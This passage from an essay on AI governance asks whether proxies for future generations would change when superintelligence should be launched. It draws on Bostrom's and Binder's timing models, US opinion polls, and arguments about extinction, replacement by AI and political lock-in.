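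He also considers giving representatives to people who might exist. Under policy A, ten billion people will live very happy lives. Under policy B, eleven billion different people will live lives barely worth living. If only the people who will exist have representatives, the representatives will approve of whichever policy is chosen. If everyone who might exist has one, B wins by eleven billion votes to ten billion. The obvious correction is to weight each vote by how much the person would gain from existing. If a very happy life is worth 80 units and a life barely worth living is worth 1, A wins by 800 billion to 11 billion.

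But under the same rule, 900 billion barely worthwhile lives would defeat A. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it, but he recognises that such a legislature would be applying total utilitarianism and that many people would object. The objection would matter in practice if a superintelligence could support populations of that size.

### Proxies who are wrong, and governments that don't care

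Even a proxy who is entitled to speak for future people may misstate their interests. Setälä distinguishes two ways politics can fail future people. Misrepresentation is a failure of judgment, in which people who speak for future generations misunderstand their interests or distort them to suit a purpose. Negligence is a failure of motivation, in which decision-makers leave future interests off the agenda, fail to find out how a policy would affect them, or hear a good case on their behalf and ignore it. The two often occur together, since a minister who did not bother to read the evidence will probably also misjudge what future people need.

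Living people can contradict someone who misrepresents them. If a politician misstates what nurses want, their union can correct him. Future people can't do this. González-Ricoy reports the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that proxies may use them as cover for their own agenda. Setälä notes that people can invoke future generations for aims as different as keeping the planet habitable and restoring an empire.

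Setälä's remedy is to have proxies defend their claims in a wider discussion, for example among randomly selected citizens who hear from experts and talk in small groups. She describes an exercise by Hara and colleagues in which half the participants played future generations, dressed for the role, and argued for their interests. The exercise showed that role-playing can change people's priorities and bring conflicts between generations into the open. Setälä expects discussion to be better at correcting misrepresentation than at correcting negligence, because when protecting the future would require a sacrifice, a group of living people may agree not to make it.

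On most long-term issues, negligence is probably the greater danger. Nearly everyone knows that future people will want breathable air, but the hard part is persuading voters to pay for it. Superintelligence is different because the right advice depends heavily on a disputed estimate of launch risk, the chance that starting the system causes an existential catastrophe.

Suppose two proxies care equally about future people. Both use the impersonal count and the earlier round figure of 80 trillion years of human life still to come, and both think a launch would bring benefits worth 1 trillion years, mainly by preventing other disasters. One puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent, so he expects a loss of 16 trillion years and opposes the launch. The other puts it at 0.1 per cent, so he expects a loss of 80 billion years and supports the launch. Neither has neglected anyone, but at least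 one is badly wrong about what would serve the people he represents.

If a proxy like this has a veto, misrepresentation is worse than negligence, because one person's mistaken estimate could decide the matter in either direction. A legislature that never thinks about future people still has a reason to avoid extinction, since its members would die too. Negligence is worse when the harm would spare people alive today, as with a system that serves its first users well but leaves their grandchildren unable to change it, because nobody would have a selfish reason to object. Even a proxy with poor estimates might then be better than none. The discussions that Setälä recommends could expose a careless argument in either case, but they could not settle a probability that AI researchers themselves disagree about.

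### Future people will disagree with one another

The last objection is that there is no single view for a proxy to express. González-Ricoy points out that generations will differ in their priorities on matters such as climate and public spending, and that people within each generation will have conflicting interests. A fifty-year delay of superintelligence would also divide future people. Some born during the delay might die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured, while those born afterward might get a safer system.

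Defenders of representation can reply that living constituencies also disagree, and that a member of parliament still represents a district where almost half the voters wanted someone else. But an election shows how many voters are on each side, while a proxy for people living in 2190 can only guess. Setälä suggests including several representatives of future generations in the same forum and letting them first discuss their position among themselves. This would make it harder for one official to present a personal opinion as the view of future people. The balance of opinion on the panel would still depend on whoever appointed it, because nobody would know how common each opinion will be.

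A proxy can avoid some of the problem by defending only what almost everyone will need. Thompson's trustees do this by protecting later citizens' power to govern themselves. A panel with that task could agree to oppose lock-in while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Campos doubts that this is representation, because trustees stand above the people they protect, whereas representatives are supposed to treat the people they represent as equals. He may be right that "representation" is the wrong word, but trustees could do the same work without being called representatives.

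### Consideration by the living

If the objections succeed, the living have to weigh the interests of future people themselves. In *What is Intergenerational Justice?*, a summary of his book, Gosseries (2024) thinks people are often too hopeful about institutions, and urges care with any claim to represent future generations or act democratically towards them. He would rather the living deliberated openly about what they owe to later people, since they disagree about it. His 2021 paper lists what remains once giving future people a say proves impossible: decisions about the future must be democratically legitimate among the living, the living have duties of justice to later generations, and they may have further moral duties that no state should enforce. Later people cannot enforce the duties of justice, so a society has to enforce them on its own members.

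Nobody can ask future people what they value, so Gosseries suggests relying more on objective standards of what is enough for a person. A parliament deliberating over superintelligence might ask whether each option would leave later people with enough food, health and freedom, without guessing at their tastes.

Voting usually adds up the interests of those who take part. As an alternative, Tännsjö thinks citizens should vote on what is morally right when they make decisions about the future, and he relies on Condorcet's jury theorem to explain why a majority might find the answer. If each of 101 voters has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters it will almost always be right. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority of the 101 will be right about 16 per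 cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Nobody knows whether voters would be right more or less than half the time on a question as unfamiliar as superintelligence.

Another approach is to keep the representatives but have them represent living people. Many people want humanity to flourish after their deaths, and a legislator can represent that concern just as she represents their views on taxes or schools. They can authorize her and vote her out. Campos thinks something like this already happens under the name of proxy representation. A proxy's authority comes from today's political system, so if she represents anything, it is that system's present interest in hearing about the future. This fully answers the authorization objection, but only because the representative for 2090 speaks for voters in 2027 who worry about 2090.

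### Children as stand-ins

Campos thinks democracies can bring in the interests of the unborn by properly representing children who are already alive. He wants governments to treat children as people they represent, but not to give them the vote. Lowering the voting age would still leave out infants, and parents voting for their children would probably vote twice for what they want. He also cites evidence that young adults take more risks than older ones.

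In the first of two steps, Campos narrows the all-affected principle to existing human beings who are subject to the law and whose politically important interests the law affects. This excludes the unborn, because they don't exist, but includes children, since laws protect them and bind them more and more as they grow up.

The second step connects children with people born later. A girl born today has an interest in growing up to use all the rights of an adult citizen. A boy born just before her eighteenth birthday will have the same interest. A government that maintains the conditions she needs for this, and does the same for the children who follow her, will also have prepared those conditions for him without ever having represented him. Campos calls children a "semi-future" constituency, the subject of his 2024 book, *The Semi-Future Democracy*.

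This argument applies quite well to superintelligence. A girl born in 2026 may live past 2100. A launch in 2040 that killed everyone or created a system nobody could correct would ruin her future, so a government that took her interests seriously would have to weigh both dangers even if it never mentioned the unborn. Campos also counts among children's interests an expectation of living alongside the generation after theirs, which gives them an interest in that generation existing.

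But the interests of living children cover only a small part of what is at risk. On the earlier round figures, people now alive have only 0.4 per cent of the years of life that humanity might have ahead of it. If a system worked well for 120 years and then failed, the failure would harm almost nobody who is a child today. Children whom governments included in deliberation as stand-ins for future people would also not necessarily care more about the future than adults do. Setälä thinks their main contribution might be to make the adults feel more for future people.

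### What is lost without proxies

If a government only considered future people, no official would have the job of objecting on their behalf and making ministers reply. Setälä warns that claims on behalf of future generations are unlikely to carry much weight in a discussion when they conflict with the interests of a large majority of participants. A proxy who could delay a launch would at least force that majority to wait and explain its position.

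Consideration is also hard to check. Anyone can find out whether a proxy gave evidence or a minister answered it, but it is much harder to know whether four hundred legislators thought about people in 2190 before they voted. A legislator can sincerely believe that she weighed the future even if she spent only a minute on it.

The living would also decide how much future people's interests counted, and nobody would be appointed to challenge them if their concern weakened. Their concern might weaken most if launching superintelligence was expected to lengthen their own lives and the main danger would come after their deaths.

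## What living people would choose without proxies

A proxy changes the outcome only if living people would have decided differently without one. One way to estimate their choice is to work out what would serve their own interests, and another is to ask them. The two methods give nearly opposite answers.

### Why self-interested people might accept a very high risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view and asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people now alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that went well could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison of a launch with Russian roulette.

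His simplest model offers two options, launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If launch risk is x, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If medicine after a successful launch added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 1,400, and the limit would be about 33 per cent.

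In general, launching now is better for living people than never launching if

launch risk < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

m0 is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m1 is that chance after a successful launch. The weights q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. Life expectancy is 1 divided by the yearly chance of dying, so m0 is 1/40 for a life expectancy of 40 years and m1 is 1/1,400 for one of 1,400 years. If the launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if it also made life twice as good.

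The 97 per cent figure is a limit on acceptable launch risk, not an estimate of the actual risk, and people who could make the launch safer by waiting should accept less. It also depends on the assumption that only average life expectancy matters. Bostrom notes that the risk could also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. Under the model, killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years would then be worthwhile, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would agree to that, even if they cared only about people now alive.

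### How long self-interested people would wait

In Bostrom's next model, launch risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The wait that maximises living people's life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

where p0 is launch risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent a year. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. With m0 and m1 as before, the formula gives these waits:

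| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

People facing a 50 per cent risk should launch at once if the risk is falling slowly. Suppose a year's wait would lower it from 50 to 49.5 per cent. The lower risk would add 7 years of expected life, but each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch, which would subtract 17.5 years. If the risk instead falls by 10 per cent a year, the first year's reduction adds 70 years, so people should keep waiting until the risk is down to about 19 per cent. Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only when launch risk starts very high and falls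 at an intermediate speed.

These results assume that a year of life in the 33rd century is worth as much as next year. If people instead discount future years at 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom calls a medium rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. In the table, people facing a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year would wait 29 years instead of launching at once.

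The limit rises from 44 to 72 per cent if life after the launch would be twice as good. Risk aversion lowers it, since few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die today or live twice as long. With a typical degree of risk aversion from health economics, the limit is about 61 per cent. Bostrom says such adjustments don't overturn his basic result, and 61 per cent is still an enormous risk. But a single assumption about patience lowers the limit from 97 to 44 per cent, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

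Bostrom also separates the time it takes to build a superintelligence from any pause before its release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly, and to slow down after a year or so. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to build quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When tests can show how dangerous the system is, developers should release it early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. He doesn't think the analysis supports any particular policy by itself, partly because real pauses can go wrong in many ways.

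The argument for haste would weaken if people had another way to escape old age. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90 per cent. Most people now alive could then expect to survive a fifty-year wait for a much safer launch. He thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. This is a serious omission, because AI systems well short of superintelligence might help to develop such a treatment.

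### The old and the young

Living people have conflicting interests in when to launch, which the averages do not show. If the launch risk is 50 per cent now and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch date at once for someone with 8 years left to live, and in about 13 years for someone with 60 years left. The real difference is probably larger, because the formula assumes a constant yearly chance of death, and a healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next 13 years.

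Sick people have the same reason as old people to want an early launch. Poor people also tend to gain from an earlier launch, since they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that a government giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore launch earlier than one that weighed everyone equally.

Bostrom rejects the view that the young should come first because people over seventy have already had a full life, though he agrees that it would lead to much longer waits. He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now often accompany it, which a successful launch might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

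Concern for relatives complicates these differences. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom suspects that such concerns roughly cancel out. They would cancel out only among living people, because a grandmother may also care about unborn great-grandchildren, who cannot care about her in return.

A Fox News poll of registered voters shows the age difference that Bostrom's model predicts. Balara (2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters under 30 were more likely to want a slower pace, and those aged 65 and over were more likely to want rapid advancement. However, most of the older voters still chose caution, and those who didn't may have been thinking about China rather than their own life expectancy.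 Gallup (2026) found an especially sharp fall in young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, which could also explain the age difference.

### What people say they want

Few surveys ask directly about superintelligence, but a poll that the Future of Life Institute (2025) released alongside its Statement comes close. The poll surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or at all, while 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the 64 per cent combines the 30 per cent of respondents who said superhuman AI should never be developed with the 34 per cent who said it should be developed only after confirmation that people could make it safe and control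 it.

The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but independent pollsters have found similar caution about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 per cent of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right and 2 per cent thought it was too slow. In October, Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

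Surveys that ask what should happen next find more support for delay than for a ban. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave US adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

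A ban gets more support when it is part of a bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 per cent of whom backed the pause and ban that Sanders and Casar had proposed. That is more than twice the share who told the Future of Life Institute that superhuman AI should never exist. Many of the bill's supporters may have liked the pause and tolerated the ban, or taken "ban" to mean "not yet". Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), published shortly before the November midterm elections, reports another poll, in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

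Together, these surveys are good evidence that most Americans would choose delay or conditions over building superintelligence as fast as possible. They are weaker evidence about what people would choose if offered Bostrom's bargain. The trade-offs that pollsters present are usually between safety and speed. In a 2025 Gallup survey, for example, only 9 per cent wanted the government to put speed ahead of rules on AI safety and data security. Respondents could choose safety without giving up anything they expected to enjoy. A respondent might answer differently if told that a ten-year delay would probably lead to her husband's death.

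People may also want caution for reasons that have little to do with future generations. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was job losses, including his own. He might support a slowdown less if he found other work, even though the danger to people born in 2090 would be the same.

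All these respondents live in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. The polls can't show what people in Nigeria or Indonesia would choose. Bostrom's argument about poverty implies that some of them have a stronger interest in an early launch, if its benefits would reach them.

### Descendants and consent

In his essay *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks few real people resemble those in Bostrom's model. He objects that the paper concentrates on how long and how well people live and leaves out most of what they want, such as the concern he himself has for future generations. He also doubts that an average person, offered a life of a thousand years, would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He cites no survey for this guess, but the American polls fit it better than they fit a 97 per cent limit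 on acceptable risk.

Even a modest concern for descendants would change Bostrom's results. With a launch risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, purely self-interested people would wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of about 19 per cent. People who also cared about later generations might give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them, even without a proxy asking them to. They could then wait nearly 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 per cent.

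Häggström calls it paternalistic to argue that people are confused about their own interests and that a rapid launch would serve them better than what they say they want. He finds this paternalism unacceptable when pursuing longer lives might carry a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies.

He thinks it reasonable to require informed consent to the launch from a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree might be asking too much, since a single refusal would block the launch. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, although the comparison with surgery raises the question, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

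A surgeon needs consent from each patient, so if 60 patients on a ward agree to an operation, the surgeon still may not operate on the other 40. Häggström's rule requires only majority consent, so it has to be defended as a demand for a global democratic decision with a high threshold. The rule also requires consent for launching but not for waiting, so people with terminal illnesses might die during a delay they never agreed to. He could reply that illness would kill them, whereas a failed launch would be something other people did to them.

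The rule would still leave out future people, but it would make it harder for a self-interested minority to gamble with their existence, because a solid majority of humanity includes many parents and many religious people whose faith gives them reasons to want humanity to continue.

### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom answered several of these criticisms in online discussions of the paper. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He said it might be one part of a more complicated view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each ethical theory gets some seats. He thinks it is useful to work out what each theory implies before combining them. His earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, and he asked whether his critics would condemn those papers too, since governments are even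 further from following that view.

He argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people now alive, and they may harm later generations on balance by leaving large debts. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from caring nothing about them. A politician who learned that everyone alive would be happy but that no more children would ever be born would call it a catastrophe, yet the model assigns no loss to the missing children.

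The critics have the stronger argument about what living people would choose. Bostrom's comparison shows that living people discount the future heavily, but his model requires them to ignore it. He is more convincing when he defends *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a study of one moral theory. Even so, readers might mistake the paper's conclusions for a complete judgment, and he hasn't published the matching analysis from the impersonal view. His introductory note to the online version says that he set that analysis aside and that it "might never get done".

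### How much a proxy could change

If living people did choose as Bostrom's model recommends, a proxy for future people could greatly change the decision. With a launch risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the living would wait eight months. A proxy who took the impersonal view could ask for a much longer delay, since Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

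Proxies for future generations would add much less to a public that already wants proof of safety. Living people share some of the concerns a proxy would raise. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Such a switch would help to preserve later people's power to change course. Proxies would matter more if living people became less cautious once a company could credibly promise to cure ageing.

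Companies and governments may not follow the public in either case. Most respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey expected someone to develop superhuman AI, although few wanted it soon. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. Executives may also have motives that Bostrom's average citizen lacks, such as profit or glory. An adviser who repeated the majority's view would probably have little effect on a government that already ignores it. A proxy with the power to delay a launch could have more effect, but largely by enforcing what living people already want, which a binding referendum might also do.

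## The case that proxies would favour caution

Most Americans already say superintelligence should wait until it is proven safe, so a proxy would change the decision mainly where self-interest favours an early launch. Two arguments suggest that a proxy for future people would then ask for a longer wait. One is that extinction would harm future people far more than a delay would. The other is that a launch could take away later generations' power to decide for themselves, whereas they can usually end a delay. One can accept either argument and reject the other.

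### The size of the future

Bostrom made the argument about extinction long before his paper on timing. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like a case for hurrying. An advanced civilisation could spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimates that it has about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. On these figures, few charities could do as much good as bringing space settlement forward by one second.

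Bostrom nevertheless ranks safety above speed, because a catastrophe would forfeit the whole future and a delay only a little of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, cutting existential risk by 1 percentage point would justify a delay of 1 per cent of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". Nobody could hold up technology for that long, so he thinks a utilitarian should simply minimise existential risk.

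The argument holds even if humanity never settles other galaxies. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts another ten thousand years, cutting extinction risk by 1 percentage point is worth a century of delay, even if life during that century had no value. It would be worth a longer delay if people lived well in the meantime.

The argument also doesn't depend on strict utilitarianism. Bostrom thinks the conclusion holds as long as a significant part of what matters adds up across people, and he allows for some discounting of the future. But heavy discounting would defeat it. At 3 per cent a year, everything after the first century would get about 5 per cent of the total weight, and a proxy told to discount at that rate would have little reason to be more patient than anyone else.

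Suppose humanity could launch superintelligence today with a 50 per cent risk of extinction, or wait 70 years and launch with a 1 per cent risk. A 55-year-old who cared only about herself might choose to launch today, since she would be dead before the later launch. A proxy who took the impersonal view would wait. If 80 trillion years of human life are still to come, the round figure used earlier, the expected loss is 40 trillion years from launching today and 0.8 trillion from launching later. This comparison leaves out the background risk that humanity would face throughout the 70 years.

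### How long a proxy would wait

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, includes background risk and asks when a launch would give humanity the best chance of survival. Launch risk starts at P0 and falls at a continuous rate k, as in Bostrom's model. Background risk is d a year, and a successful launch ends it. If the launch comes after t years, humanity's chance of survival is

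e^(−dt) × (1 − P0 × e^(−kt))

The first part is the chance of getting through the wait, and the part in brackets is the chance that the launch then succeeds. To find the best time, call the launch risk at any moment P. Waiting lowers it by kP a year. Waiting also costs d × (1 − P) a year, because a background disaster would destroy the chance of a successful launch. Humanity should keep waiting as long as kP is the larger of the two, and should launch when they are equal. That happens when launch risk has fallen to

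P = d / (d + k)

which takes

t = (1/k) × ln[ P0 × (d + k) / d ]

In Binder's example, launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year and background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. If launch risk starts at 20 per cent, a proxy for all future people should wait 29 years, until launch risk is just under 1 per cent. Waiting gives humanity a 96 per cent chance of survival, compared with 80 per cent if the launch happens today.

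Bostrom's result for living people rests on the same reasoning. In this example, they would wait eight months and launch at a risk of about 19 per cent. The difference between eight months and 29 years arises almost entirely because a living person's yearly chance of dying, about 2.5 per cent, is 25 times humanity's yearly chance of extinction.

The table compares the two waits for other starting risks and rates, with background risk kept at 0.1 per cent.

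| Launch risk today | Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait for living people | Best wait for humanity's survival | Launch risk when the proxy would launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | none | none | 5% |
| 5% | 10% | none | 16 years | 0.9% |
| 20% | 1% | none | 79 years | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% | none | 170 years | 9% |
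| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years | 0.9% |

A proxy would usually wait much longer than living people would, but not always. If launch risk is 5 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, a year's wait removes 0.05 percentage points of launch risk and adds almost 0.1 points of background risk, so even the proxy should launch at once. A higher background risk would shorten the proxy's wait in other cases too. Binder points out that if background risk never falls to zero, waiting for ever makes extinction certain. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival therefore has a reason to delay superintelligence, but not to forbid it permanently, however dangerous it is.

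These results rest on several assumptions:

- Launch risk falls steadily for as long as people wait.
- Background risk stays constant during the wait, and a successful launch removes it completely.
- Nobody else launches first.
- Every future in which humanity survives is equally good, and what happens to people during the wait doesn't count.

The last assumption obscures a large harm. At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year wait, and many of them might have lived if a superintelligence had cured their diseases.

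The assumption that nobody else launches first is probably the least realistic. Binder expects most governments and companies to care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and so to accept higher risks. Suppose a new safety technique cuts launch risk from 25 to 15 per cent. A self-interested government would now launch, although a proxy for future people would still want to wait. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques could increase existential risk. In the model, however, that government would have launched within three years without the technique, at a risk of 19 per cent. The technique does harm only if someone more cautious would have stopped the launch during that time, which a proxy with the power to delay it might do.

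### How fast waiting lowers the risk

The length of the wait depends heavily on how fast safety research lowers launch risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan instead infers a rate from a scenario. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that strict safety rules could cut the chance of losing control of AI from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treats those rules as a one-year pause and calculates that, to produce this reduction, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of the danger from all later models, or about 64 per cent a year.

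If launch risk fell that fast from 20 per cent, then under the waiting rule a proxy would wait about five years and living people about two. People who are very optimistic about safety research have less to gain from appointing proxies, because the proxies would ask for only a few more years.

Estimates of the starting risk vary even more widely, but they affect the wait less. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent, and a forecasting group that gave 25 per cent for an AI takeover by 2100. If launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, a proxy who starts from 5 per cent waits 16 years and one who starts from 75 per cent waits 42. The difference is this small because halving the risk takes 6.6 years at any starting level.

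The value of a pause also depends on what people do during it. In Gan's model, AI systems already in use remain dangerous during a pause, so a pause makes things worse unless the research done in that time prevents more danger than those systems cause. Gan models an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. At the usual level of safety research, a pause is most valuable at the start of this period and does more harm than good by month 16.

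Bostrom, by contrast, expects the most useful pause to come late, once researchers can study the finished system. Gan tests a version of this idea by assuming that, as models improve, research becomes three times as productive and half of what researchers learned from the first models no longer applies to the last. The best time to start a one-year pause then moves from the beginning to month 9. But the timing matters much less than whether there is a pause at all, since the later pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points and the earlier one by 45.

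A proxy would also have to choose between a fixed delay and a fixed safety standard. In Gan's scenario, meeting the standard takes at least 17 months of research even with all computing power devoted to safety, and developers have 30 months before a rival could catch up. If research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, meeting the standard takes at least 34 months, which is longer than developers have. If a law delays superintelligence only until a set date, the risk on that date is therefore uncertain. Requiring a safety standard instead would limit the risk, but nobody would know in advance how long the delay would last. A proxy who accepts Bostrom's reasoning should prefer the standard, because a few extra years of delay would make little difference to future people.

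### Whether more future people means more caution

The argument from the size of the future depends on the impersonal view, as Bostrom recognised in 2003. He wrote that if only people now alive count, extinction would be a huge disaster, but one comparable with poverty and disease, and the chance of living to enjoy advanced technology would be a strong reason to develop it quickly. A proxy who takes the narrow person-affecting view cannot count the future lives lost to extinction as a reason for caution.

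The argument also depends on future lives being worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since most people think typical lives today are worth living and a civilisation able to settle the galaxies could probably provide lives at least as good. But Binder's model leaves out futures full of suffering. If future lives were bad on average, a larger future would be worse, and the same arithmetic would count against protecting it. A proxy who feared this would need to consider both whether anyone survives a launch and what kind of future it makes likely.

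Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, raises a different objection in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth empty, but an AI system that killed everyone would still be there and could build a civilisation of its own. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He argues that it would be terrible for the eight billion people who died but would not forfeit the rest of the future. The deaths would then have to be weighed against the lives that faster medical progress could save.

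The philosopher William MacAskill partly agrees. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he suggests that another species or an alien civilisation might eventually take humanity's place, which could make preventing extinction 75 per cent less valuable. On Bostrom's figures, cutting extinction risk by 1 percentage point would then justify a delay of 2.5 million years instead of 10 million, which hardly changes the conclusion. Even if an AI civilisation were 99 per cent as good as a human one, avoiding a 1 percentage point risk of replacement would still justify a delay of 100,000 years.

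Barnett therefore needs a stronger claim, which he makes in another essay, *The standard case for delaying AI*. He argues that an AI civilisation could turn out much better or much worse than a human one, and that nobody should assume without evidence that it would be worse. One reader replied that saying the two would have comparable moral value is already a strong claim. How a proxy should respond to Barnett's argument depends partly on her mandate. If AI systems replaced humanity, a proxy for future humans would lose everyone she represents, however well those systems lived. But a proxy for all future minds would have to judge which civilisation would be better, and might be unable to.

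Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by 10 percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by 1 point. In the example where launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first ten years of waiting remove 13 percentage points of risk, while the last ten years of the proxy's 29-year wait remove less than 2. Barnett doesn't accept the model, but even if he did, he would probably reject those last ten years.

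### Lock-in and later generations' freedom to decide

A launch could take away humanity's power to choose even if humanity survives. MacAskill describes how a dominant government might do this with an AI system it fully controlled. The government writes a constitution and trains the system to enforce it. It puts the system in charge of the police and the army, and stores copies in many places so nobody can destroy them all. Whenever the system changes, the government reloads the original to check that the new version still follows the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

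Dictators have always died, and their successors have often changed course. With superintelligence, rulers might live indefinitely or shape the next generation's values so that people approved of their rule. Such a regime might not need to watch its citizens. It could also start with only temporary control. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks people may already be able to achieve it.

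Making superintelligence safe would not remove this danger, because such a government would want a system that obeys its owners perfectly. MacAskill expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgment, but if it is even roughly right, a proxy who considered only extinction risk would miss much of what is at stake.

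Unlike the argument from size, the argument from freedom doesn't require a vast future population or the impersonal view. The woman born in 2090 could object to losing the power to change the rules even if her generation would have used it no better.

Later generations might well choose better because they would know more. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that any superintelligence would kill everyone, and thirty years of research would show whether this is so. Launching now gives humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival. Waiting gives it about 97 per cent, because people would launch only if the research showed that it was safe, and they would face a background risk of about 3 per cent in the meantime. Later generations might also choose better values. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had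 fixed their morals permanently two thousand years ago. He thinks people today would make the same mistake if they fixed theirs.

### Keeping options open

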